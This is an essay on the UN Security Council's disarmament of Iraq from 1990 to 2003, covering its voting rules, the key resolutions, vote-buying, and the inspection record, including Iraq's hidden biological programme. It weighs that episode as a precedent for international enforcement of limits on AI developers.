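# The Disarmament of Iraq under Security Council Mandates, 1991–2003, as a Model for Enforcing Limits on AI Developers

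## What the Iraq mandate was, and why it is cited for AI

In April 1991, five weeks after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq's army out of Kuwait, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and every ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect the biological, chemical and missile programmes, and gave the nuclear part to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. A trade embargo dating from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait was to stay in force until Iraq complied. Iraq's government accepted these terms but, according to the Arms Control Association's chronology *Iraq*, then deceived and obstructed the inspectors until they left in late 1998. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, entered the country in November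 2002 and left in March 2003, days before the United States and Britain invaded.

People who want binding international limits on AI now cite this episode as a precedent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, cites UNSCOM and the 1998 bombing of Iraq in support of a clause on stopping forbidden AI projects. Whether the precedent supports their case depends on how the Security Council works and on what it did about Iraq.

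### How the Security Council decides

The Council has fifteen members. The United States, Russia (until 1991 the Soviet Union), China, France and Britain hold permanent seats. The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Non-procedural decisions need nine votes in favour, and Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, requires these to include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". A "no" vote from any permanent member therefore defeats a resolution, a power known as the veto. Any seven members can also block a resolution by withholding support, because that leaves at most eight votes in favour.

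Read literally, Article 27 lets a permanent member block a resolution by abstaining as well as by voting against it. The political scientist Ian Hurd, in an article on the Council and international law, recounts that the great powers promised the other delegations in San Francisco in 1945 that abstentions would have this effect. Practice departed from that promise almost at once, after a Soviet delegate walked out of a meeting and the remaining members took decisions without him. The United Nations' *Voting System* now describes abstention as the choice for a permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to stop it. Much of the Iraq record depends on this practice. China abstained on the 1990 vote that permitted war, and China, France and Russia all abstained on the resolution that created UNMOVIC.

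Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, which covers peaceful settlement. The requirement does not apply under Chapter VII, which covers coercive measures, so a permanent member can veto such measures against itself.

The Council must find a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression" under Article 39 before it coerces anyone. The Charter's drafters deliberately left "threat to the peace" open-ended. According to Hurd (2014), in *The UN Security Council and the International Rule of Law*, the finding is a political judgement, so the Council does not have to show that its target broke any law, and each finding becomes a precedent for later ones. Iraq's seizure of Kuwait was an easy case. The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, a guide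 to the Council's practice, lists harder ones, including internal conflicts, terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Hurd adds drug trafficking and under-regulated financial flows.

On this reading, the Council could declare an AI project a threat to the peace if nine members voted to and no permanent member vetoed it. The host state could not avoid enforcement by calling its AI industry an internal affair. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, but it exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

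Once the Council has made its finding, it can choose measures under Article 41 or Article 42. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force, including cutting trade, transport and communications, breaking off diplomatic relations, arms embargoes, travel bans and financial restrictions. Under Article 25, these decisions bind every UN member, including those that argued against them. They can also apply to people and activities within states. Since 1999 the Council has required governments to freeze the assets of particular people, and in 2001 it required all of them to make financing terrorism a crime. On paper, it could order every government to cut off a particular AI company or outlaw a particular kind of AI work. Courts may limit how governments carry out such orders. Hurd describes the *Kadi* case, in which the European Court of Justice annulled an EU regulation that froze a Saudi man's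 assets because he was on a Council list, partly because he had had no chance to be heard.

Article 42 lets the Council turn to force when it considers that sanctions "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate", so it need not try sanctions first. The Charter provided for special agreements under which governments would place troops at the Council's call, but governments never concluded any. The Council instead authorizes willing states to use force that Article 2(4) of the Charter would otherwise forbid. Unlike a sanctions decision, which binds every member, an authorization obliges no state to fight. It depends on a state with the means and the will to act on it, and for Iraq that state was always the United States.

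A resolution "under Chapter VII" may rest on Article 41, which covers measures short of force, or Article 42, which covers force, so the label alone does not permit force. The Council on Foreign Relations' *IRAQ*, a short background piece, conflates the two when it says of the 1991 disarmament resolution that Chapter VII "authorizes the use of force to enforce it". The Security Council explicitly permitted force in 1990, and governments argued until 2003 over whether that permission was still in effect after the 1991 ceasefire.

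### From the invasion of Kuwait to the invasion of Iraq

The dates below come from the Arms Control Association's chronology, UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* and UNMOVIC's equivalent list. Vote counts are in the order for, against, abstaining.

- **2 August 1990:** Iraq invades Kuwait; the Council demands withdrawal in Resolution 660 (14–0–0, Yemen absent).
- **6 August 1990:** The Council imposes a trade embargo on Iraq in Resolution 661 (13–0–2).
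- **29 November 1990:** The Council authorizes force if Iraq stays past 15 January, in Resolution 678 (12–2–1).
- **17 January to 28 February 1991:** A US-led coalition drives Iraq out of Kuwait.
- **3 April 1991:** The Council sets ceasefire and disarmament terms in Resolution 687 (12–1–2); Iraq accepts on 6 April.
- **23 October 1997:** Five members, including China, France and Russia, abstain on a demand that Iraq cooperate.
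- **16 December 1998:** Inspectors leave Iraq, and the United States and Britain begin three days of air strikes.
- **17 December 1999:** The Council replaces UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in Resolution 1284 (11–0–4).
- **8 November 2002:** The Council tightens inspections in Resolution 1441 (15–0–0); they resume on 27 November.
- **17 to 18 March 2003:** President George W. Bush issues an ultimatum and inspectors leave; the invasion follows within days.

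UK Parliament's *HC Deb 15 October 1990 vol 177 c745W* (1990) contains the British government's table of the first two votes, and the UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 678* (1990) and *Resolution 687* (1991) are the official texts for the next two. No permanent member voted against either resolution. Support in the later votes fluctuated rather than steadily declining. Three permanent members withheld their support in 1997 and again in 1999, yet the whole Council voted for resolution 1441 in November 2002, as the Christian Science Monitor's *Timeline* confirms. Four months later the five permanent members, who had all supported the demand on Iraq, split over how to enforce it.

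### Three kinds of enforcement

Governments can enforce a limit with the Council's authorization, under a treaty whose parties agreed to the penalties in advance, or on their own judgement. People who argue about Iraq, or draw on it to argue about something else, often shift between these three bases.

The embargo of August 1990 and the war of early 1991 are clear examples of action that the Council decided on or authorized. Such action can be taken against a target that has not signed or consented to anything, and it gives other states a legal basis for joining in. Its weakness is that any permanent member of the Council can veto it.

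Under a treaty, a government's consent replaces a Security Council vote. By joining, the government accepts inspections, and perhaps penalties, before anyone has accused it of anything. The nuclear system only partly works this way. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes how the IAEA can inspect facilities and report violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the Security Council. The treaty thus settles who looks for a breach, but coercive penalties still go through the Council, where they can be vetoed. The 2025 AI draft would go further, with the treaty itself authorizing what it terms Protective Actions against the development of superintelligence.

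Treaties did not stop Iraq from pursuing nuclear and biological weapons before 1991. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had signed, though not ratified, the convention against biological weapons. A treaty also does not bind states that never join it. Its signatories could not lift the UN Charter's ban on force against such a state by agreeing among themselves, because Article 103 ranks members' duties under the Charter above their duties under any other agreement.

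States sometimes use force on their own judgement. The UN Charter allows this only in self-defence against an armed attack (Article 51), but governments have gone well beyond that. Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in June 1981 without any mandate. The Arms Control Association notes that the raid reportedly led Iraq to intensify its secret nuclear weapons effort, which is a reason for caution about using strikes to end a programme permanently. The strikes on Iraq in December 1998 surprised other Council members, and some condemned them.

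Governments also dispute which kind a given action belongs to. In his ultimatum of 17 March 2003, reported by RFE/RL, Bush claimed both that the United States had a "sovereign authority to use force in assuring its own national security" and that the Council had authorized force in its resolutions of 1990 and 1991. Hurd takes the second claim as a sign of how much influence the Charter's rules had, since even an administration with little liking for the UN felt it needed them. A less generous reading is that a government that cannot get a new resolution can use an old one with broad wording.

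### The question for AI

The question is whether several governments would jointly approve sanctions, seizure or force against a developer that refuses limits they consider necessary.

A defiant developer is a company or state project that continues AI work that a group of governments has jointly declared unacceptable. Its staff and computers are in the territory of a host state, and if that state enforces the limits with its own police and courts, other governments have little to decide. The hard case is a host state that cannot or will not enforce them. Sanctions would then probably hurt the host's economy as well as the developer, and sending foreign agents to seize a data centre without the host's consent would raise much the same problem under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter as an air strike.

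The question is whether governments that already agree about the danger would also approve coercion. Over Iraq, the Council split on whether to approve it. Russia and France wrote in a February 2003 memorandum, summarized in the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*, that "Iraq must disarm" and that its cooperation was not yet fully satisfactory. They also wrote that force should be a last resort and that the time for it had not come.

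Advocates of a ban on superintelligence openly acknowledge that it would need to be backed by coercion. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows that signatories may have to use military force against a state determined to press ahead. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who works on treaty design at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure among the possible measures against violators. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, is more guarded. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, he writes that governments already agree on a good deal, such as not wanting AI to go rogue or to help people make biological weapons, and that an inspection agency may prove necessary. But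 he doubts that one would settle the geopolitical disputes, citing Iran as evidence.

The attempt to disarm Iraq is informative because it was long, its target was unwilling, and the inspectors and the Council left a detailed record. Most arms control starts with a bargain. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article on what arms control can teach AI governance, opens with the test-ban talks of 1963, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Nobody negotiated such a limit with Iraq, and UNSCOM had the right to inspect any site without notice. In April 1991 Iraq declared 53 long-range missiles and no biological weapons programme, and it admitted to an offensive biological programme only in July 1995. The measures used against Iraq, from an embargo to limited strikes and finally invasion, also include nearly every one that a coalition might consider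 against a defiant developer. The Council's five permanent members stayed the same throughout, apart from Russia's succession to the Soviet seat, which makes it possible to ask what changed when their votes did.

The technology is a poorer match. AMC Insights (2026) points out that sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, while a cluster of AI chips can train medical models as easily as dangerous ones. The difference is partly one of degree, because inspectors in Iraq also had to track ordinary goods with military uses, and UNMOVIC was still revising its lists of them in 2001.

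The obvious difference is that Iraq had just lost a war. The Los Angeles Times (1991) described the terms as among the strictest measures of surrender in military history, and reported that Iraq's ambassador to the UN called the resolution "very bad" and an infringement of Iraqi sovereignty. Iraq still accepted within three days. Its army had collapsed, the embargo was eight months old, foreign troops were on its soil, and the formal ceasefire would take effect only once it accepted. The coalition had coerced Iraq before the Council made its demand. Governments facing a defiant AI developer would first have to agree to coerce its host state, which might not have invaded another country and might hold a Security Council veto.

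## How the Council authorized force and set the ceasefire terms, 1990–91

The Security Council authorized war over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait 119 days after condemning it, and adopted twelve resolutions in that period. The two that matter most for what followed are Resolution 661 of 6 August 1990, which imposed an embargo, and Resolution 678 of 29 November, which authorized force. In the ceasefire terms of April 1991 (Resolution 687), the Council kept most of the embargo but gave it a new purpose, and affirmed the authorization without stating whether anyone could still act on it.

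### The embargo

*Security Council resolution 661 (1990)*, sponsored by ten of the Council's fifteen members, required every state to block imports from Iraq and occupied Kuwait, stop its own people from selling to either, and cut off money to the Iraqi government. The Council exempted medical supplies and, "in humanitarian circumstances", food. A committee of all fifteen members would monitor the embargo. Its stated purpose was to make Iraq withdraw and to restore Kuwait's government, and did not include limiting Iraq's weapons programmes.

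The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Thirty-Third Meeting* (1990) shows that some governments voted for the embargo as an alternative to war. Sir Crispin Tickell, for Britain, said that sanctions should not be regarded as a prelude to military action, because their aim was to avoid the circumstances in which it might arise. Malaysia's ambassador said that his government supported them on the premise that they would remove the prospect of unilateral military action by outside powers. The resolution's operative text did not bind any government to that premise, and its preamble affirmed the right of collective self-defence, which Washington and London regarded as a sufficient legal basis for force without another vote.

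The Soviet Union had the most to lose among the permanent members. Its delegate called the vote a difficult decision because it affected long-standing relations with Iraq, but said that Moscow's principles ruled out double standards. Moscow had already stopped arms deliveries. China's ambassador explained his vote less fully, saying that his government opposed the violation of Kuwait's sovereignty and that many Arab countries were pressing for the measure.

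Cuba and Yemen abstained, though neither defended the invasion. Cuba's ambassador, Ricardo Alarcón, objected that the US mission had faxed members an almost identical draft on the evening of 3 August, before they knew that Iraq had announced it would start to withdraw. He also accused the Council of acting selectively, because it had imposed no comparable sanctions over Israel's 23-year occupation of Arab territories, South Africa's occupation of part of Angola for about 15 years, or the US invasion of Panama seven months earlier. Yemen's ambassador, Abdalla al-Ashtal, said that his president had spent three days visiting Iraq, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, seeking an Arab settlement. He feared that outside powers would use the resolution as a pretext to intervene.

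Alarcón's complaint did not weaken the case against Iraq, but it fairly described enforcement under a veto. Colombia's ambassador, who co-sponsored the embargo, said the veto had kept the Council from imposing sanctions in earlier conflicts, and he welcomed that the five permanent members were now acting together. Iraq was an unusual target because no permanent member was willing to protect it.

### "All necessary means"

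The Council then tightened the embargo in stages. On 25 August it let warships stop and inspect shipping, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining. According to GulfLINK (1996), an American military archive on the Gulf War, the Council confirmed in September, by 14 votes to one, that the embargo covered aircraft, and in October, with two abstentions, it held Iraq liable for the costs of its aggression. On 28 November all fifteen members condemned Iraq's attempt to change the make-up of Kuwait's population. All five permanent members voted for each of these resolutions.

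The next day the Council adopted Resolution 678, which gave Iraq "one final opportunity" to comply by 15 January 1991. If Iraq failed to, the states cooperating with Kuwait could use "all necessary means" to uphold and implement Resolution 660, which demanded withdrawal, and the relevant resolutions that followed it. They could also use those means to restore international peace and security in the area. It is much harder to determine when an area is at peace and secure than whether Iraqi troops have left Kuwait, and the British and American governments would rely on this second purpose for the next twelve years.

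The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had resisted an explicit reference to force, and the US secretary of state, James Baker, settled for the euphemism. The Associated Press reported that all Council members agreed the phrase would permit a military strike. Thirteen of the fifteen members sent their foreign ministers to the vote, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). Baker chaired the meeting because the United States held the Council's rotating presidency that month.

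Cuba and Yemen cast the two votes against, according to the UN Security Council's voting record. Cuba's foreign minister argued that the text gave the United States and its allies a free hand to make war. Yemen's representative, Al-Ashtal, objected that the Council was granting authority without accountability, since the UN would have no part in commanding the forces that acted in its name. China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, said his government could not support a text permitting military action but would abstain because it also wanted Iraq out of Kuwait. Malaysia voted in favour but said the Council was not writing a blank cheque for excessive force. The Council's approval arguably met Malaysia's earlier objection to unilateral action, although it left Washington to run the war.

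### What the votes cost

At the August meeting, Iraq's ambassador had alleged that a single state wrote the embargo resolution and pressured the others into supporting it. He added that the United States was using the $675 million it owed the UN as leverage. He offered no evidence, and the American and British ambassadors dismissed the charge. The evidence of pressure before the November vote is much better, and some of it comes from Baker, who collected the votes. In his memoir *The Politics of Diplomacy* (1995), he recalled meeting his Council counterparts in person and acknowledged cajoling, threatening and occasionally buying votes.

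The resolution needed nine votes and received twelve, so four supporters would have had to change their minds to defeat it, whereas China or the Soviet Union could have vetoed it alone. The largest known benefits went to those two countries.

China needed a way out of its isolation. After the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, Washington had suspended high-level visits and opposed most World Bank lending to Beijing. The day after China abstained, President George H. W. Bush received Qian at the White House. Within about a week, the World Bank approved a loan to China of roughly $114 million for rural industry. Washington had previously tolerated only lending for basic needs.

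The Soviet Union was short of food and foreign currency. On 12 December 1990 Bush waived the trade restrictions of the Jackson–Vanik amendment, a US law that linked trade benefits to freedom of emigration, and offered up to $1 billion in credit guarantees for buying American farm goods. The Gulf monarchies also promised Moscow credit, commonly reported as about $4 billion.

The United States punished Yemen for its vote by cutting its aid by a sum usually given as $70 million. According to a widely repeated account, an American diplomat had told al-Ashtal minutes after the vote that it was the most expensive "no" he would ever cast. Yemen lost far more when Saudi Arabia withdrew the privileges of Yemeni workers and hundreds of thousands of them went home, but that began in September 1990, in response to Yemen's general sympathy for Iraq rather than to the November vote. The cancellation of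 nearly $7 billion of Egypt's military debt was not a reward for a vote either, because Egypt was not on the Council and instead contributed troops.

These dates suggest that the benefits were given in exchange for votes, but they do not prove it in each case. Bush wanted to help Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms anyway, and Soviet emigration had risen sharply, which was the legal ground for the waiver. China also got much of what it wanted for an abstention, so either Washington asked for little or it had never expected more. Accounts of rewards for Colombia, Ethiopia and Zaire are less detailed and seldom include amounts. There is better evidence that such payments were normal. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) that US aid to a developing country rose by 59 per cent on average when it held an elected seat, and by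 more in years when the Council had important business.

A coalition seeking authorization against an AI developer could probably win over elected members by similar means, but it is hard to see what the coalition could offer a permanent member to authorize coercion on that member's own territory.

### Weston's criticism of the grant

In *Security Council Resolution 678 and Persian Gulf Decision Making* (1991), Burns Weston, an international lawyer at the University of Iowa, questioned the legitimacy of the whole process by which the Council responded to Iraq, though he did not dispute that Iraq had committed aggression.

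First, the legal basis was unclear. The Council cited Chapter VII without naming an article. Article 42 fit poorly because the Charter's drafters had expected the Council to direct the forces it used, as did Article 51 because states acting in self-defence do not need the Council's permission. Weston also objected to the pressure the United States had applied to get the votes, and to how quickly the Council gave up on sanctions. It authorized force 115 days after imposing the embargo, without formally finding that sanctions had proved inadequate.

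His most consequential objection was that the authorization had no limits. The Council barred states from using force before a set date but gave no date by which they had to stop. It did not restrict their weapons, targets or war aims, and it gave no UN body a say over operations. It asked the states concerned only to keep it regularly informed. It could not withdraw the authorization without a new resolution, which the United States could veto.

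International lawyers disagreed about the war's legal basis. Eugene Rostow argued that it was collective self-defence, undertaken at Kuwait's request, and that the Council's vote added political support to a right Kuwait's allies already had. On this view the resolution's open wording does little harm, because self-defence is already limited by necessity and proportion. Thomas Franck and Faiza Patel preferred to read the resolution as an exercise of the Council's own police power, and thought the Council could act through willing states even without a standing UN force. Oscar Schachter thought the resolution was compatible with either reading, and that the Council was free to set few limits if it chose.

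The replies answer Weston's doubts about legality in 1991 better than his worry about open-endedness. If the allies' authority came from self-defence, it should have ended when the armed attack on Kuwait was over. If it came from the Council, its limits depended on the text of the authorization, which set almost none. The missing limits did little damage in early 1991, because the coalition stopped after expelling Iraq's army and left Saddam Hussein in power. They mattered later, when the United States and Britain argued that the same authorization still covered them.

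### Resolution 687, clause by clause

The Council adopted the ceasefire terms with Cuba voting against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council Resolution Affirming Earlier Resolutions and Setting Forth Terms of Cease-Fire* (1991). Ecuador, which had its own border dispute with Peru, was uneasy about the Council imposing a boundary settlement.

The UN Security Council put the disarmament terms in paragraphs 8 to 13 and set a tight timetable for them.

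| Paragraphs | Requirement | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| 8(a) and 9 | Iraq declares its chemical and biological weapons, agents, research centres and factories, and surrenders them to UNSCOM | Declaration within 15 days |
| 8(b) and 9 | Iraq declares its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 km, with major parts and production plants, and destroys them under UNSCOM's supervision | Declaration within 15 days |
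| 9(b) | The Secretary-General plans UNSCOM's creation and the disposal of these items | Plan within 45 days; completion within 45 days of approval |
| 10 | Iraq undertakes not to use, develop, build or acquire any of these items again, under long-term monitoring | Monitoring plan within 120 days; no end date |
| 12 and 13 | Iraq gives up all nuclear weapons work and places weapons-usable material under the IAEA's exclusive control | Declaration within 15 days; disposal plan within 45 days, completed within 45 days of approval; monitoring plan within 120 days |

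On this schedule, disposal would have ended about three months after the vote, but UNSCOM was still working on it seven years later. The Council seems to have expected a defeated government to hand over a list and then the items on it, and it had no separate timetable in case that government hid anything.

The Council guarded against incomplete lists by letting inspectors visit both the sites Iraq declared and "any additional locations" that UNSCOM chose. UNSCOM held this power for the nuclear inspections too, so the IAEA depended on it to name undeclared sites. The mandate covered research, development, support and manufacturing facilities as well as finished weapons. This made it much more useful but also much harder to complete, because a pharmaceutical plant or a university laboratory might fall under it.

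The missile limit worked differently because Iraq could keep ballistic missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres and the industry that made them. Inspectors would therefore have to judge how far a given design could fly. A missile flies farther with a lighter warhead or more fuel, but the resolution did not specify what warhead weight or fuel load to assume when measuring range.

The Council was settling a war, and disarmament was one of several things it wanted from the resolution. Paragraphs 2 to 6 dealt with the border with Kuwait and created a demilitarized zone, extending ten kilometres into Iraq and five into Kuwait, with UN observers. Paragraphs 16 to 19 made Iraq liable for the damage caused by its invasion and set up a fund, financed by a share of its oil exports, to pay claims. Paragraph 32 required Iraq to renounce terrorism.

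### How the embargo would end

By April 1991 Iraq had left Kuwait and Kuwait's government was back, so the embargo's stated purpose from August 1990 had been met. The Council kept the embargo but attached new conditions to it, with different ones for Iraq's exports and imports.

Under paragraph 22, the ban on Iraq's exports, above all oil, would end once the Council had approved the compensation programme and agreed that Iraq had completed all the actions in paragraphs 8 to 13. The Council immediately allowed food sales to Iraq, subject to notification, and created a faster procedure for essential civilian goods. Under paragraph 21, it would review the remaining restrictions on sales every two months, based on the "policies and practices" of Iraq's government and how far Iraq had carried out the Council's resolutions. Paragraph 24 kept the arms embargo in place until the Council decided otherwise.

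The export rule offered Iraq a fairly definite bargain, in which it could sell oil once it disarmed, but the import rule was vague because almost any conduct could count as a policy or practice. Iraq would have noticed this difference when deciding whether to cooperate. Both rules also required the Council to act before restrictions ended, so any one permanent member could keep them in place by withholding its agreement, a power known as the reverse veto.

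### When the ceasefire began

Under paragraph 33, a formal ceasefire would take effect once Iraq officially notified the Secretary-General and the Council that it accepted the terms. Iraq accepted them in a letter of 6 April but denounced them as unjust. Iraq also confirmed that its National Assembly had approved the resolution and that its Revolutionary Command Council, the country's highest authority, had made the decision legally binding, so it could not easily disown its acceptance. According to the United Nations' published record, the Council's president then replied that the conditions in paragraph 33 had been met and that the ceasefire was "therefore effective".

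The ceasefire took effect between Iraq on one side and Kuwait and the states cooperating with it on the other. The Council wrote the terms but did not name the UN as a party. Supporters of the later strikes on Iraq argued that parties to a ceasefire could respond when the other side broke it. Opponents replied that because the Council had set the conditions, it should decide the consequences of a violation.

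### What the Council left undefined

The Council never clearly stated who would judge whether Iraq had complied, except that the Council itself would do so for lifting the ban on exports. UNSCOM and the IAEA would inspect, but the resolution did not empower either to certify that Iraq was disarmed, and it did not specify how much proof the Council needed. Paragraph 22 also required Iraq to complete the action in paragraph 10, an undertaking not to acquire forbidden weapons again. One could argue that Iraq completed this action by making the promise, or that it could never complete it because it could always break the promise later.

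Resolution 687 also listed no penalties for a breach, though the obvious consequence was that the embargo would continue. In the preamble the Council warned of "grave consequences" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons again, but it gave no such warning about hiding them or blocking inspectors. In paragraph 34 the Council decided to "take such further steps as may be required" to implement the resolution and secure peace in the area. This most naturally means that the Council would choose those steps. The paragraph does not mention member states acting on their own, whereas Resolution 678 had explicitly authorized them to act.

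In paragraph 4 the Council guaranteed the border and decided to take "as appropriate all necessary measures" to that end, but it used no similar phrase for disarmament.

The hardest of these questions was whether the 1990 authorization of force had lapsed, and the text supports both answers. In paragraph 1 the Council affirmed all thirteen of its earlier resolutions on the crisis, including Resolution 678. The ceasefire also depended on Iraq's accepting the terms, which suggests that the permission to use force was only suspended and could return if Iraq broke them. This became known as the revival argument. But the Council affirmed those resolutions "except as expressly changed below", and it listed a formal ceasefire among the goals of the changes. It also noted that the coalition intended to withdraw from Iraq as soon as possible, which seems inconsistent with giving the coalition a standing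 right to use force.

Resolution 686, which set provisional terms on 2 March 1991, is perhaps the best evidence that the permission to use force had ended. In it, the Council expressly recognized that the authorization remained valid while Iraq carried out those terms. Resolution 687, adopted a month later, was much longer and more detailed but included no such statement. China abstained on 678 and 686 but voted for 687. That fits the reading that 687 did not continue the permission, although China may simply have wanted the war formally over.

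## Inspection: what Iraq declared, what was found and what could not be proved

Inspectors were still checking Iraq's declarations when they left in December 1998, and again when they left in March 2003, although the Council had expected the banned weapons to be gone within months. By 1994 they had overseen the destruction of most of the chemical weapons that survived the 1991 war. Iraq had secretly destroyed its biological weapons and most of its remaining long-range missiles in the summer of 1991, which broke the Council's rules and left Iraq unable to prove that they were gone.

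### The inspection cycle

UNSCOM's *Disarmament* (1999) describes a three-step system. Iraq would disclose everything it had, UNSCOM would verify the disclosure, and Iraq would then destroy or surrender the banned items under supervision. Long-term monitoring was meant to stop Iraq from starting again.

Iraq's first declarations were so incomplete that the Council tightened the rules within months. In Resolution 707 of August 1991 it demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" and unconditional access to any site, record or vehicle. In Resolution 715 of October 1991 it approved plans for monitoring factories and laboratories that could serve civilian or military purposes. Iraq resisted Resolution 707 until 1992 and Resolution 715 until late 1993. In Resolution 1051 of March 1996 the Council required Iraq and its suppliers to report sales of dual-use goods, and allowed inspectors to follow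 the goods from the border to the factory that used them.

The UN and Iraq settled the inspectors' rights in an exchange of letters in May 1991. According to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq’s proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), inspectors could enter any place without notice, copy records, interview staff, take photographs from the air and send samples abroad. The IAEA had experience of inspecting nuclear sites, but no international body had inspected biological weapons or missile programmes. Governments were still negotiating the treaty that bans chemical weapons, so UNSCOM had to work out many of its procedures during the inspections.

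UNSCOM worked with few people. Its headquarters had no more than a dozen officers and experts at first and just over 60 staff in 1998, more than 40 of them on loan from governments. Up to 100 others worked at its monitoring centre in Baghdad. Most visiting inspectors joined only one or two missions. The Council had decided that Iraq should pay for the inspections out of oil revenue, but Iraq refused until 1996 to sell oil on the UN's terms. UNSCOM meanwhile relied on frozen Iraqi assets and donations. Governments also lent it aircraft, laboratories and photo analysts.

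Inspectors tested Iraq's declarations with what they called a material balance. They added up what Iraq had imported and produced, subtracted what it had used, lost or destroyed, and looked for the remainder. This worked best for missiles. Iraq had imported 819 operational Scuds, Soviet-designed missiles with a range of about 300 kilometres, and the supplier provided their serial numbers. Inspectors dug up fragments of destroyed missiles, compared the serial numbers and by 1997 had accounted for 817. For other goods, they depended on foreign governments to say what their companies had sold, and in January 1999 UNSCOM was still waiting for several governments to answer.

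Inspectors found some of their best evidence by chance. In 1992 a team visiting a state construction company found a diagram on the director-general's wall that showed every project the firm had completed, including nuclear, chemical, biological and missile plants. In 1995 inspectors found a telephone directory for the headquarters of the Military Industrialization Commission, which ran Iraq's arms industry, and used it to work out which factories belonged to which programme.

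### What the inspectors destroyed

Iraq said it had produced about 3,850 tonnes of mustard and nerve agents since 1981 and used more than 101,000 chemical munitions in combat. Between 1991 and 1994 inspectors oversaw the destruction of 22,000 filled and more than 16,000 unfilled munitions, 690 tonnes of agent and over 3,000 tonnes of the chemicals used to make it. Iraqi workers burned the mustard in an incinerator built from the weapons programme's equipment. More than 100 experts from 25 countries served with the UN group that supervised the work, and none suffered a serious injury.

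UNSCOM also supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles and 50 warheads in the 1990s, along with launchers and fuel. In 1996 it had Iraq demolish Al Hakam, its main biological weapons plant. The IAEA blew up Al Atheer, where Iraq had planned to build nuclear weapons. According to *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* (Ritter, 2000), the agency had eliminated the infrastructure for making a bomb by 1995. Scott Ritter headed UNSCOM's unit on Iraqi concealment until August 1998, when he resigned in protest at what he saw as weak support for inspections.

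Monitoring seems to have worked as well. Iraq hid two banned missile projects in 1992 and 1993 but halted them once monitoring was fully running. Inspectors found no sign that Iraq had resumed making chemical or biological weapons after 1991. Ritter adds that UNSCOM uncovered secret Iraqi deals for missile technology in Russia, Ukraine and Romania before any came to fruition. All the deals were for a missile that Iraq was allowed to have.

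### What Iraq hid

Before the war the IAEA had regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites without discovering that Iraq was trying to build a bomb. In September 1991 an IAEA team led by David Kay found files on the weapons programme in a Baghdad office building. Iraqi officials would not let the team leave with the files, so the inspectors kept them and stayed in the car park for four days until Iraq gave way. *Iraqi Violations of UN Resolutions since the Gulf War* (1997), a Washington Institute chronology, records that the Council's president demanded the team's immediate release with all its papers.

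The inspectors could not force their way out, so they depended on governments to put pressure on Iraq. According to an article in The Conversation, Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, used the threat of military action sparingly enough to keep the Council behind him. Iraq often gave in, and the allies carried out fewer air strikes than they threatened.

Iraq denied for four years that it had a biological programme. By the time inspectors first looked for one in August 1991, Iraq had removed documents, decontaminated buildings and prepared cover stories. It admitted only to military research at one site, Salman Pak.

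Inspectors first visited Al Hakam in September 1991, after Iraq had described it as a civilian plant for making products such as animal-feed protein. They noticed its air defences, bunker-like buildings, remote site and weak economic rationale. But only one laboratory tested their samples, and it found nothing. The plant's safety containment was also so poor that the inspectors, who were used to Western standards, doubted that anyone would make dangerous germs there. Iraq later explained that it had accepted the risk to its workers.

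UNSCOM eventually made its case from import records, which showed that Iraq had bought far more growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, than its hospitals and laboratories could plausibly have used. The Washington Institute reports that in spring 1995 UNSCOM told the Council that Iraq had not accounted for 17 of 22 tonnes of biological material. On 1 July Iraq admitted producing biological agents in bulk but still denied putting them into weapons.

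On 8 August Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq's government, afraid of what he might reveal, led inspectors to a large cache of documents at a chicken farm and blamed him for hiding them. It then admitted filling 25 missile warheads and 157 bombs with biological agents, and said it had secretly destroyed them all in 1991.

Inspectors had already handled some of the biological weapons but had no reason to test them for germs. In October 1991 UN chemical specialists supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs made for biological agents, and in 1992 others examined fragments of biological munitions that Iraq passed off as chemical ones.

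Kamel's defection changed how UNSCOM judged everything else it had been told. On 20 June 1995, seven weeks before he defected, UNSCOM had reported good progress on missiles and chemical weapons. According to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*, a summary of that report, UNSCOM believed the remaining uncertainties did not fit a pattern of concealment. It later concluded that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years, and withdrew earlier findings in Iraq's favour because they had mostly relied on Iraq's word. From then on it wanted documents or physical evidence for every claim and investigated how Iraq hid things, which took inspectors into the offices of the security services that protected Saddam.

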